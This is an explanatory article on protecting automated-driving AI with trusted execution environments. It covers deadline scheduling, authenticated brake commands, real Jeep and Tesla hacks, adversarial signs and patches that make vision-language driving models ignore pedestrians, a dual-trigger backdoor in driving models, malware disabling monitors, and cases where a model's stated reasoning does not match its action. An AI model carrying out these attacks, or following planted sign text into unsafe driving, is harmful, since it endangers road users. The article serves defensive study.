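AvaGPU increased the running time of standard GPU programs by an average of 15.87 per cent in the Normal World and 15.58 per cent in the Secure World. The largest increase was 18.49 per cent. Saving and restoring registers added the most time, followed by checking for the signal to suspend. Programs that did not use the GPU slowed by an average of 2.25 per cent. A carmaker would have to accept this slowdown even on journeys when no one attacks the car.

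The researchers also ran ten ordinary tasks alongside ten malicious ones that flooded the GPU with work. Without AvaGPU, the ordinary tasks missed all their deadlines. With it, they missed deadlines only when they needed more than 69 per cent of the available time. The prototype gives priority to the tasks that repeat most often, and the result matches the theoretical limit for that scheduling method. To guarantee that tasks meet their deadlines under this method, designers have to leave almost a third of the computer's time unused.

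### What AvaGPU takes for granted

AvaGPU's guarantee depends on the processor, the GPU and its firmware, the secure timer, all the software in the Secure World and the modified compiler. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and they assume that the trusted software has no vulnerabilities and that protected tasks do not attack one another. Dropping the last assumption in a test version raised the average overhead for protected tasks from 15.58 to 16.40 per cent.

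The designers also have to know each critical task's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take. They use it to work out whether all the tasks can meet their deadlines and when a task should reach each progress marker. If the estimate is too low, a protected task can miss its deadline even without an attack. Because AvaGPU's compiler changes the code and therefore its timing, carmakers would have to repeat their timing tests and have the modified programs certified again.

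An attacker might also slow the detector itself. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that use specially chosen inputs to make an algorithm take longer, and cite one against detectors that use lidar, a laser sensor. Killing other GPU tasks would not help against such an attack, because the detector's own work causes the delay.

### DeepTrustRT: scheduling inference inside the TEE

DeepTrustRT, the 2024 system that compresses a network and runs it in the Secure World a few layers at a time, also aims to meet deadlines. Babar and Hasan measured about 20 milliseconds of overhead each time a program on a Raspberry Pi opened and closed a session with the Secure World, 18 of them from opening the session.

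The paper's example has three networks that must run every 700, 1,500 and 3,000 time units. Their calculations take 290, 270 and 290 units per run, which is about 69 per cent of the processor's time. The networks have eight, six and eight layers, and each entry into the Secure World takes another 20 units. If every layer enters separately, the total rises to 105 per cent, so the networks cannot all meet their deadlines. With two entries per network, the total is 79 per cent and all three meet their deadlines.

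The system runs the task with the earliest deadline first. But OP-TEE, the trusted operating system it uses, does not let an urgent task interrupt one that is already running in the Secure World, so priority inversion can occur there as well. Babar and Hasan include this wait in their test of whether a set of tasks can meet its deadlines. For every interval of length *t* that they check, they require

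*h*(*t*) + *b*(*t*) ≤ *t*

where *h*(*t*) is the processor time that tasks need within the interval and *b*(*t*) is the longest time an urgent task may have to wait.

In a test with drone autopilot software, two tasks missed their deadlines when the layers entered the trusted execution environment separately, and none did when DeepTrustRT grouped them. The system is still too slow for a car, since protection added more than five seconds to YOLOv3-tiny's response time on the Raspberry Pi.

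The attacker in DeepTrustRT's threat model wants to steal the neural network and does not try to delay it. The programs that open the sessions run under Linux, so a hostile Linux could keep them from starting. DeepTrustRT's timing guarantee therefore depends on a cooperative operating system, while AvaGPU's does not.

Later work has mostly improved scheduling without adding defences against a hostile operating system. *Optimizing Confidential Deep Learning for Real-Time Systems* (Babar, 2025) extends DeepTrustRT to a fixed-priority scheduler, where grouping layers let up to five times as many task sets meet their deadlines as running each layer separately. *RTInfer*, which runs several neural networks on the small GPUs in devices, manages competition among legitimate tasks.

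### Stopping safely after a missed deadline

A carmaker also has to decide what the car does when the detector misses a deadline. The car might use the previous list of objects for one more frame, slow down if the next list is late too, and eventually stop. If Linux runs this fallback, malware that delays the detector can also disable the fallback.

The fallback is better placed in the Secure World, where a reserved timer can start it without Linux. The FOSDEM talk *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to* describes a similar idea, adding a real-time scheduler to OP-TEE so that critical programs keep running when Linux has failed or an attacker controls it. In a car, the fallback would also need its own access to the internal network, because it could not brake if Linux controlled the only connection. It should also be simple enough to run without the GPU, which may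 be causing the delay.

But a fallback in the Secure World shares a chip, a power supply and a trusted operating system with the detector it backs up, so a crash in OP-TEE or a fault in the chip could disable both. The last resort therefore has to be outside the driving computer. For example, the brake ECU could slow the car if it receives no valid message for a certain time. The Secure World could still hold the key that authenticates those messages, so that malware couldn't forge them to keep the brake ECU from acting.

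The time limit is a compromise. If the car stops after a single late frame, an attacker who can cause a short delay can stop it on a motorway. But if it waits half a second at 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 7 metres without new information about what is ahead.

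## SECV: checking commands on their way to the brakes

Even if the pedestrian detector recognises the pedestrian in time and nobody tampers with its output, the car won't brake until the planner's command reaches the brake ECU. Malware along the way could drop or change that command, or send its own command, unrelated to what the camera saw. Shielding the neural network does not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the network.

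SECV, the 2026 design by Kayondo and colleagues, protects one part of a command's route to the brakes, from an application on the car's connected computer to the gateway. It does not run a neural network.

### From the mobile network to the Jeep's brakes

Messages inside a car mostly travel over a controller area network (CAN), a shared line on which every attached ECU receives every message. A CAN message has a number that identifies its type, but nothing that proves who sent it. In a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, a message of type 04F0 whose first byte is 01 switches on the left indicator, whichever computer sends it. Valasek and Miller (2015) worked out this message and others in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. Some types also contain a checksum, but its formula is not secret. Valasek and Miller found it in a firmware update for the car's parking module.

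Their attack started from the mobile network, where the Jeep's head unit (the computer behind the radio and touchscreen) had an open service that let anyone who connected run commands. This gave the researchers control of the head unit, but a second chip stood between it and the CAN lines and would send only a fixed set of messages. That chip accepted unsigned firmware, so in about 25 seconds the researchers could install a version that passed on any message they liked.

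Kayondo and colleagues write that this gave control of the brakes, engine and transmission at highway speeds, but Valasek and Miller claim less. They disabled the brakes with a diagnostic message meant for mechanics, and most ECUs ignore such messages above about 5 to 10 miles an hour. The same restriction applied to the engine and steering, but not to the transmission. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a *Wired* reporter who experienced the transmission attack on a highway.

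The researchers also sent the message that the Jeep's collision prevention system uses to apply the brakes, while the real system was reporting that there was no need to brake. The brake ECU responded to the contradiction by switching collision prevention off entirely. That is a sensible defence against forged braking, but it suggests an easier attack on the pedestrian at dusk. An attacker who can send contradictory messages may be able to disable automatic braking without controlling the brakes.

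Chrysler released a patch in July 2015 and recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator blocked the connection the attack had used.

### Synacktiv's attacks on Tesla

Tesla's cars have a gateway that filters messages between the infotainment computer and the vehicle's CAN lines. Berard and Dehors (2023) describe in *Security of connected cars with Tesla as example* how their company, Synacktiv, still got messages through.

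In 2022, Berard and Dehors broke into a Tesla over Wi-Fi and took over the program that manages the car's network connections. Tesla had sandboxed the program but still let it build raw network packets, which bypassed the firewall. The gateway converted those packets into CAN messages. Berard and Dehors call these messages "legitimate CAN packets", apparently because they were of types that the gateway allows. A filter that checks only a message's type cannot detect whether malware sent the message.

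In 2023 the team started from Bluetooth, gained full control of the infotainment computer and then took over the gateway. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) traces the gateway takeover to poor error handling during firmware updates. According to TechSpot's *Hackers put the triple whammy on a Tesla Model 3* (2023), the team could operate the lights, horn, wipers and boot lid. They thought they could do more but had no proof. An attack through the mobile network followed in January 2024.

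The Jeep and Tesla attacks follow the same pattern, which Kayondo and colleagues also find in attacks on Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars. The attacker enters from outside, takes over the connected computer, and gets past the gateway by replacing its software or sending messages it accepts.

### How SECV checks a message

SECV gives the gateway evidence of which application sent a message. This is difficult because the applications run under Linux, which the attacker may control.

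Kayondo and colleagues therefore divide Linux into a smaller inner kernel, which manages memory and processes, and an outer kernel, which contains the device drivers and network software that have a history of vulnerabilities. The outer kernel cannot write to the inner kernel's memory or change the tables that control access to memory. SECV assumes that an attacker can take over the outer kernel but not the inner one.

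A braking command from an application would then go through these steps:

1. Measured boot. When the car starts, the connected computer hashes its software in stages and sends the hashes to the gateway, protected by keys that the carmaker installed at the factory. The gateway's HSM compares the hashes with approved values.
2. Shared key. The HSM cannot export the keys it generates, so it supplies random data instead. The Secure World derives a key from this data and sends an encrypted copy back to the HSM. Both sides use this key until the car restarts.
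3. Permissions. The carmaker signs each application together with an encrypted list of the message types it may send. The inner kernel checks the signature before the application starts and passes the list to the Secure World.
4. Sending. Each application has its own message buffer in memory, which the outer kernel can read but not change. Only the Secure World can operate the CAN hardware, so the Linux driver has to give it the address of the message. Since each buffer belongs to one application, the address reveals the sender. The Secure World then checks the message type against that application's list.
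5. Signature. If the application has permission, the Secure World signs the message and sends it.
6. Gateway. The HSM checks the signature. The gateway then applies its usual filters and passes the message on to the brake ECU.

The "signature" is a message authentication code made with the shared key, so the gateway could produce one too. This matters little, because a compromised gateway can already send the brakes any command.

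Identifying the sender by address is safer than labelling the message, because the outer kernel could forge a label. An earlier system, TeeCheck, also sends CAN traffic through the Secure World but trusts Linux. Kayondo and colleagues object that a compromised Linux could skip the calls to the Secure World. Under SECV, skipping those calls would not get a command to the CAN hardware, because Linux has no other way to reach it.

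SECV keeps the Secure World small by moving into it only the parts of the driver that send and receive messages. The design adds about 5,900 lines of trusted code. That count appears to exclude OP-TEE, which the Secure World part runs on, and the existing Linux code that moves into the inner kernel. A flaw in Linux's memory management could therefore still defeat the scheme.

### The security analysis

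Kayondo and colleagues argue through a series of attacks on paper and do not report carrying them out against the prototype. For a forged braking command, their analysis comes to this:

| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Installs a new application | The carmaker's signature is missing, so it does not start |
| Takes over a music application and sends a braking command | The message type is not on its list, so the Secure World drops it |
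| Uses the outer kernel to forge a message in other memory | The address belongs to no application, so the Secure World drops it |
| Submits the address of an old message again | The buffer is no longer marked as in use, so the Secure World drops it |
| Writes directly to the CAN hardware | The hardware blocks access from Linux |
| Replaces the operating system before start-up | The hashes do not match, so start-up halts or the gateway blocks traffic |
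| Takes over an application that may send braking commands | The command goes through, subject to a limit on the number of messages |

The last case is the most serious. A limit on the number of messages can stop a flood, but one command to brake hard on a motorway may be enough to cause a crash.

SECV's threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and direct attacks on the TEE. The connected computer signs its first hashes with a key that early boot software can read, so a voltage fault during start-up could undermine the later checks, as with Tesla's computer.

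SECV also assumes that the network behind the gateway is free of attackers. *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS Sensors* (Berard, Imbert and Dehors, 2024) describes an attack that shows why this may not hold. In March 2024, in its fourth Tesla attack, Synacktiv broke into the unit that unlocks the car and also receives tyre pressure readings over Bluetooth. The team imitated a tyre sensor and exploited an error in the code that reads a sensor's certificate. The unit connects directly to the vehicle's CAN line, so the team could then send any message on it. SECV would not have checked those messages because they never passed through the connected computer.

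Berard and colleagues found this attack much easier than their three earlier ones because the small unit, unlike the infotainment computer, had few layers of defence. Tesla quickly fixed the error, but a carmaker that adds SECV to its connected computer should expect attackers to look for units like this one.

### Speed and lost messages

The prototype runs on NXP's S32G3, a chip made for vehicle networks. Eight Arm Cortex-A53 cores act as the connected computer and four smaller Cortex-M7 cores host the gateway, which has its own HSM. In the main tests, the two sides communicated over CAN.

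When the connected computer sent messages without pausing, SECV added a mean transmission overhead of 6.5 per cent. It was higher for 8-byte messages (11.1 per cent) than for 64-byte ones (1.6 per cent) because shorter messages leave less time to process each one. These figures exclude cryptography. In a separate test with one millisecond between messages, authentication added 0.18 milliseconds to a message and its reply. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels less than 3 millimetres in that time. Kayondo and colleagues state that CAN messages typically tolerate a delay of up to 10 milliseconds, so the checks are fast enough.

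SECV also lost more messages in these extreme bursts, though only 8-byte ones. The loss rose from 9.5 per cent without SECV to 11.0 per cent with it. The 11.0 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain, because the detailed results for SECV list almost exactly as many messages received as sent. At one message per millisecond, neither setup lost any. The researchers also replayed traffic recorded from real cars, which contained no gaps shorter than a millisecond, and again lost no messages.

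If the planner sends a braking command only once and the message is lost, the car does not brake. If the planner repeats the command every 10 milliseconds, one loss delays braking by 10 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 centimetres. If losses were independent and occurred at the burst rates, three commands in a row would be lost about 0.13 per cent of the time with SECV and 0.09 per cent without it. But losses in a burst are unlikely to be independent, because a buffer that is too full for one message is probably too full for the next.

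The longest possible run of lost messages is therefore more useful to a safety engineer than the average loss rate. A counter in each message lets the brake ECU detect missing messages.

Malware can also discard messages on purpose. Messages still pass through the outer kernel on their way to the Secure World, so an attacker who controls that kernel can drop a braking command. SECV prevents forged commands but cannot force Linux to deliver real ones. A failed start-up check has a similar effect, since the gateway may then block all messages from the connected computer. Kayondo and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off in favour of safety. That is reasonable if the computer only runs navigation and entertainment, but if the car relies on it for emergency braking, blocking its messages removes a safety function.

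### A permitted command can still be wrong

A valid signature shows that a message came from an application permitted to send that type of message and that nobody changed it between the application's buffer and the gateway, but the command may still be wrong.

Suppose the planner runs as an application under SECV and is allowed to send braking commands. It would normally receive the detector's list of objects through the outer kernel. If malware in that kernel deletes a pedestrian from the list, the planner has no reason to brake, and SECV has nothing to reject because no one has forged a message. The same happens without an attack if the detector fails to recognise the pedestrian.

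Checks on the car's behaviour could catch some wrong commands. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Technical Sessions* (2025) lists a framework that learns how a vehicle should behave in particular situations and monitors CAN traffic for deviations. It might flag full braking on a clear motorway. It would probably not flag a car that keeps its speed on a town street, because that is normal unless someone is in the way.

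### Linking the detector to the brakes

Proof of execution, as in VECODI, covers the step from the camera to the list of objects, and SECV covers the step from an application to the gateway. Using both would still leave a gap between them, because neither shows that the command followed from the list. To close it, a carmaker would have to add several things:

- The detector's proof would have to cover a time or a frame number, so that the planner could reject an old list.
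- The planner would have to run in a protected environment, check the detector's proof and produce a proof of its own that ties the command to that list. It would need similar evidence for its other inputs, such as the car's speed.
- The Secure World would have to check the planner's proof before signing the command, in addition to checking the list of permissions.
- The brake ECU would have to verify the command itself, because SECV's protection ends at the gateway.

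Time and message size limit how this could work. VECODI's signatures take far longer than a CAN message can be delayed. Authentication codes with shared keys are faster, but the one in SECV's test was 32 bytes long, and a classic CAN message holds only eight bytes of data. The larger proofs would have to stay on the driving computer, which would send only a short code to the brakes.

Industry plans already contain some of these parts. A diagram by GlobalPlatform (2023), which publishes specifications for TEEs, shows the driver-assistance computer with encryption for AI models and SecOC, a standard method of authenticating messages between ECUs. *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle* (2026) proposes a hardware security architecture for automated vehicles that covers interfaces, cryptography and the supply of keys, all anchored in a hardware root of trust. But a car can encrypt its model and authenticate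 its messages without connecting the two, so the planner between them can still send a command that does not match what the model detected.

A complete chain would also need a signed message when the planner decides not to brake. Otherwise the brake ECU could not distinguish that decision from a brake command that malware had discarded. In the case of the pedestrian at dusk, every link would pass verification, and the brake ECU would receive an authentic message not to brake.

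## Altered road signs: a correct run that gives a wrong answer

An attacker can make a car misjudge the road without touching its computers, by changing what its camera sees. For example, a few printed stickers can keep a neural network from detecting a stop sign that people can still read easily. Researchers have shown this many times in the laboratory. Hiding a sign from production cars has proved much harder, but making them detect a sign that isn't there may be easier.

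### Thirty attacks on four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack of this kind on a car's commercial sign recognition system, using altered speed limit signs. Two later studies also tested commercial systems, but each covered only one car model.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars, borrowed or rented, from best-selling brands in the US. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested.

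The team recreated three published attacks that hide a sign with stickers. Since the cars' networks are secret, they designed each pattern to fool a public detector and then tested whether it also fooled the car. They used two public detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were 30 combinations of car and pattern. The researchers drove past each sign three times.

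In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car, it succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for patterns tested on unfamiliar detectors. One of the three attacks had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it worked on none of these four.

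The team drove only three times per combination, so some of the 28 may work occasionally. An attack that works half the time would fail all three drives in one case out of eight. The team also drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. At normal speeds, a car has less time to recognise a sign, which should make hiding it easier.

### Why a fake sign has better odds

This may be partly because cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

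To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are *n* such moments and the attack works at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

hiding a real sign: *p*ⁿ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time and faking 96.9 per cent. Earlier studies usually reported the average success per camera frame, which here would be 50 per cent for both attacks. When Wang and colleagues took the cars' memory into account, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, even though its designer knew the network's weights.

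However, memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not remember signs also resisted all six attacks, and the car on which two of them worked did remember signs.

Fake signs have since worked well on real cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or logos but that detectors read as road signs. They drove two cars of undisclosed brands past the pictures, ten times in each scenario. In 97 per cent of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Only 21 per cent of survey respondents thought the pictures contained a real sign.

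A car that obeyed a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. But in the real cars, the researchers only watched the display. They used a simulator to test the effect on driving, and there a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

### Driving models that read language

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems in a simulator, in a scene much like the one at dusk. A car approaches a crossing at 30 kilometres an hour while a pedestrian walks across. The attacker has replaced the advertisement on a roadside bus shelter with a specially designed pattern.

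The attacker does not need the model's weights to design the pattern. A program makes small random changes to it, shows the result to the model, and keeps moving in the direction that brings the answer closer to "accelerate, the road is clear". This took about 6,000 queries. The pattern greatly reduced how often the models mentioned the pedestrian:

| Model | Frames with pedestrian mentioned, no pattern | Frames with pedestrian mentioned, with pattern |
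|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The models' unsafe recommendations typically continued for six to eight consecutive frames, taken half a second apart. At that speed, a car travels 25 metres in three seconds.

VECODI's query limit would hardly hinder an attacker who can show test images to the camera, because a detector runs 6,000 times in less than four minutes of normal driving.

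Ordinary words on a sign can also mislead a driving system. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs on a system built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model now well out of date. A sign that read "Proceed" had no effect at first when pedestrians were on a crossing, but changing its colours made the system drive on. Across a set of street images, signs with optimised words and colours produced the command the attacker wanted about 82 per cent of the time.

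The team also put a printed sign on an obstacle in front of a small robot car. GPT-4o's output mentioned a possible collision but still told the robot to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Neither study tested a production car, so the results show a weakness in this type of model but not how often it would cause a crash.

### Following the frame through the computer

Suppose the bus shelter at dusk carries such a pattern, and the car has every protection discussed so far. The frame then takes this route:

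1. The camera records the street, including the pattern. The image is authentic, and a proof that it came from the sensor would be valid.
2. The DMA controller writes the frame into Secure memory, where malware cannot change it.
3. The approved program runs the network with the approved weights, and their hashes match.
4. The network finishes on time and outputs an empty list.
5. The planner receives that list unchanged, with a valid signature.

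The network computes *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*) from its weights *w* and the frame *x*. A TEE can help show that *w* is the approved set of weights, that *x* is what the camera recorded and that *y* is the result of computing *f* on them. But the car is only safe if *y* matches what is on the road, and none of these guarantees covers that. The attacker changes the scene so that the network computes a wrong *y* from an authentic *x*.

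In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) carried out a physical attack of this kind by projecting false lane lines onto the floor in front of a small robot vehicle. The robot's network steered by the false lines, and they conclude that "the model operates correctly on its input". They also attacked the robot's software, for example by replacing camera images before the network received them and changing steering values after the network produced them.

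A TEE can stop the software attacks. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes another, in which the attacker alters the image data just before it enters a driving model. The Tencent researchers similarly replaced the camera image from within Linux on an older Tesla. To prevent such attacks, the carmaker must protect the whole path from the camera to the neural network. The camera interface and its DMA controller must belong to the Secure World, and the frame must stay in protected memory until the network has read it.

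If a camera signed each frame before sending it, the receiving computer could detect some kinds of interference with the camera but not others. *AD²* (2026) lists an attack that uses sound to disturb the sensors of a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture, and another that uses electromagnetic signals to add coloured stripes on the way from the camera to the processor. The computer could detect the stripes but not the blur, because the camera would sign an image that was already blurred.

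| Where the attacker acts | Example | Can a TEE stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | Stickers, a printed pattern, projected lane lines | No |
| On the camera or its cable | Sound, electromagnetic signals | Not the sound; the signals only if the camera signs its frames |
| In memory, before the network runs | Malware replaces the frame | Yes, if it protects the whole path from the camera |
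| In memory, after the network has run | Malware empties the list of objects | Yes, if the planner verifies the list |
| In the timing | Malware delays or drops frames | Only with guaranteed access to the processor, the accelerator and the camera |

### A vendor's claim about adversarial machine learning

The All About Circuits article *An Example of Securing In-Cabin AI using TEE* calls a TEE "an excellent countermeasure" to a list of threats that includes adversarial machine learning. An employee of the chip maker Microchip co-wrote the article, which promotes a Microchip chip for cameras that watch the driver and passengers.

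The claim is reasonable under the article's definition of adversarial machine learning, which is malware that changes the memory holding the sensor data. The proposed design keeps camera data in a separate protected zone, so malware elsewhere on the chip should not be able to reach it. But researchers normally use the term for any input designed to mislead a network, including a sticker on a sign. A carmaker that read the claim in this sense would buy a TEE and still have no protection against stickers. For the cameras in the article, the equivalent might be a pattern on a cap that makes a sleeping driver appear awake.

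The article lists the AI model among the things to protect, but none of the five protected zones it describes is for the model, which runs in a different part of the chip.

### The same failure without an attacker

A correct run can give a wrong answer even when nobody has altered the scene. In the simulator tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the three models failed to mention the pedestrian in 5 to 10 per cent of frames without the pattern on the bus shelter.

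One reason is that dangerous situations are rare and so make up little of the training data, as Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*. A network that has seen few people in dark coats at dusk may not recognise the next one. The labels can also be wrong. If the people who marked pedestrians in the training images overlooked those in dark clothing, the network learned to treat them as background. A TEE then protects the faulty weights as it would protect good ones.

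A backdoor is a deliberate version of this problem. Someone trains the network to show a hidden behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a backdoor for driving models that needs two triggers at once, a certain piece of graffiti in the scene and a certain mixture of languages in the text. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to contain both.

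If the attacker plants the backdoor before the carmaker signs the model, for instance through a supplier or the training data, every later check succeeds. Secure boot accepts the model, and a VECODI token correctly identifies it as the approved one. Encrypting the weights may make the backdoor harder to find, because outside researchers can't examine the network. Once someone discovers the backdoor, the TEE does help. The carmaker can use remote attestation to find which cars still have the affected version, and the version counter can stop anyone from reinstalling it after an update.

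### How the standards divide the work

Vehicle standards assign these failures to different fields of engineering according to their cause. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* lists the main ones among those that the company's inspection laboratory covers. Applied to the car at dusk, they divide the work roughly as follows:

| Standard | Date | Subject | Example at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
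| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Engineering a vehicle to resist cyberattacks | Malware deletes the pedestrian from the list |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 | Legal approval of a carmaker's management of cyber risks | The carmaker must show the authority how it deals with such malware |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 (second edition) | Faults in electronics and software | A flipped bit changes a weight |
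| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough | The network fails to recognise a dark coat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI components, including their training data | The training images contain too few dark coats |

A TEE mainly helps with the first two. It can contribute to ISO 26262 if it also detects accidental changes to memory, but it does little for the last two.

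An altered sign is hard to place in this division. It is a cybersecurity matter because someone intends harm, but nobody has broken into the car, and the weakness is in the network's performance. If dirt or fading caused the same error, the case would clearly belong under ISO 21448. A carmaker therefore has to decide which team is responsible. The security team may be unable to improve the network, and a safety team that tests ordinary street scenes may never try a pattern designed to mislead the network.

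### What TEE evidence adds to a safety argument

Before selling an automated car, a manufacturer prepares a safety argument, a set of claims with evidence that the car is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and a test result applies only to the software and weights that the engineers tested.

A TEE can link the test to the car on the road. Secure boot and attestation provide evidence that the car has loaded the tested version, and proof of execution provides evidence that this version produced a given output. None of these is evidence that the network recognises enough pedestrians or that the test scenes resemble real streets.

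Testing has to establish those claims, and for rare scenes this takes a great deal of data. Suppose a carmaker wants to be 95 per cent confident that its detector misses at most one in 10,000 pedestrians in dark coats at dusk. It needs *n* independent test scenes without a single miss, where

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives about 30,000 scenes for this one situation. Even then, the result would not apply to a pattern that an attacker designs later.

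Different types of sensor can catch some of the remaining errors. NVIDIA recommends diverse and redundant sensors, computers and software. Radar and lidar do not need daylight to detect a person, and a printed pattern made to fool a camera is unlikely to fool them in the same way. But radar and lidar can't read a speed limit, so the car could check the sign against a map instead. This would expose a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, but the map might also contradict a genuine temporary limit at roadworks.

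### Monitors, and how a TEE can protect them

Runtime monitors, which are separate programs that check for problems while the car is driving, are still unreliable at detecting altered scenes. Ma and colleagues tested one defence that reduced the success rate of their fake signs to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of real signs. With another defence, the detector found 97 per cent of real signs, but the fake ones still worked 83 per cent of the time.

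A simpler check is for the car to wait until several frames agree before it acts, but Fernandez and colleagues found that the models' errors lasted too long for this to help. A monitor that watches for unusual delays could easily detect dropped camera frames, which cut the frame rate by about 75 per cent in the robot tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but it could miss projected lane lines, which changed the rate by only 4 per cent.

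An attacker using malware to hide a pedestrian has good reason to switch off the monitor first, whatever it checks. A TEE can prevent this by running the monitor in the Secure World on a reserved timer, as it does for a missed-deadline fallback. The monitor also needs its own protected connection to a sensor, because Linux could otherwise supply it with old data.

A monitor can be small enough to fit in protected on-chip memory. Ranjbar and colleagues describe one that looks for unusual patterns in lidar data and needs only 98 kilobytes, less than the couple of hundred kilobytes of such memory that Arm considers typical. It was right 90.2 per cent of the time in a test with artificially added obstacles. A monitor that is wrong about one time in ten should not trigger an emergency stop by itself, but it could reduce the car's speed until another sensor confirms that the road is clear.

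## Attested explanations: what they show about a model's reasons

After a crash, an investigator will want to know why the detector missed the pedestrian. A signed output shows which network produced the empty list, but not why. The calculation involves millions of weights, almost none of which means anything on its own. Several methods turn such a calculation into an explanation a person can read, and a TEE could sign that explanation as it signs an output. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output, and a signed explanation could sound plausible without being faithful.

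### Scores from altered images

LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, treat the network as a black box. To explain a decision about an image, they typically hide parts of it, run the network on each altered version and estimate how much each part contributed to the result. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the idea that both methods share, which is to find a simple formula *g* that behaves like the network *f* for inputs close to the original. The best *g* is the one that minimises

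Σ *π*(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the altered images *x*′. The factor *π* gives more weight to versions that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The result is a weighted sum with one weight for each part of the image, and these weights are the explanation.

An empty list is of little use to either method, because it usually stays empty when another part of the image disappears. Both methods need the score that the detector computed for "pedestrian" before it compared that score with a threshold. The carmaker would have to give the explainer this score, although the planner never uses it.

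SHAP sets its weights using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. For an image with *M* patches, the contribution of patch *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of patches that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the network's score when only the patches in *S* are visible. The SHAP value of patch *i* is the average change in the score when *i* is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the patches one at a time.

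Suppose the image at dusk has only two patches that matter, the pedestrian's coat and legs, and the detector reports a pedestrian if the score reaches 0.5:

| Visible patches | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Legs only | 0.40 |
| Coat only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Revealing the legs raises the score by 0.30 if the coat is hidden and by 0.15 if it is visible, so the legs contribute 0.225 on average. Revealing the coat lowers the score by 0.05 if the legs are hidden and by 0.20 if they are visible, so the coat contributes −0.125 on average. The two contributions add up to 0.10, the difference between the scores with both patches visible and with neither. According to this explanation, the pedestrian's dark coat lowered the score.

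With 50 patches, there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so in practice a program has to estimate the contributions from a sample.

### Gradient maps

Someone who has the weights can calculate how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the pedestrian score. These values are the gradient, and a gradient map displays them as an image in which the most influential pixels stand out. Calculating them takes one run of the network and one pass backwards through its layers.

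*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of a model with two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), the two weights. For a deep network, the gradient is different for every image and describes only the effect of very small changes. A saliency map can show that a slightly brighter sleeve on a pedestrian would have raised the score, but not whether a white coat would have prevented the collision.

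### Reasons in words

Driving models that process language can generate a written reason for a decision. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, for example, output reasoning as text alongside a planned path. An investigator will find a sentence such as "the crossing is clear, so maintain speed" much easier to use than a map of pixels.

But the sentence is another output of the model, and the planned path may not depend on it. In the robot test by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but still directed the robot to move forward.

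An investigator can test whether the path depends on the model's stated reason by changing that reason to "a pedestrian is crossing" and letting the model continue from there. If the path stays the same, the stated reason did not determine it. If the path changes, the stated reason has some influence, though the model may also respond to things it does not mention.

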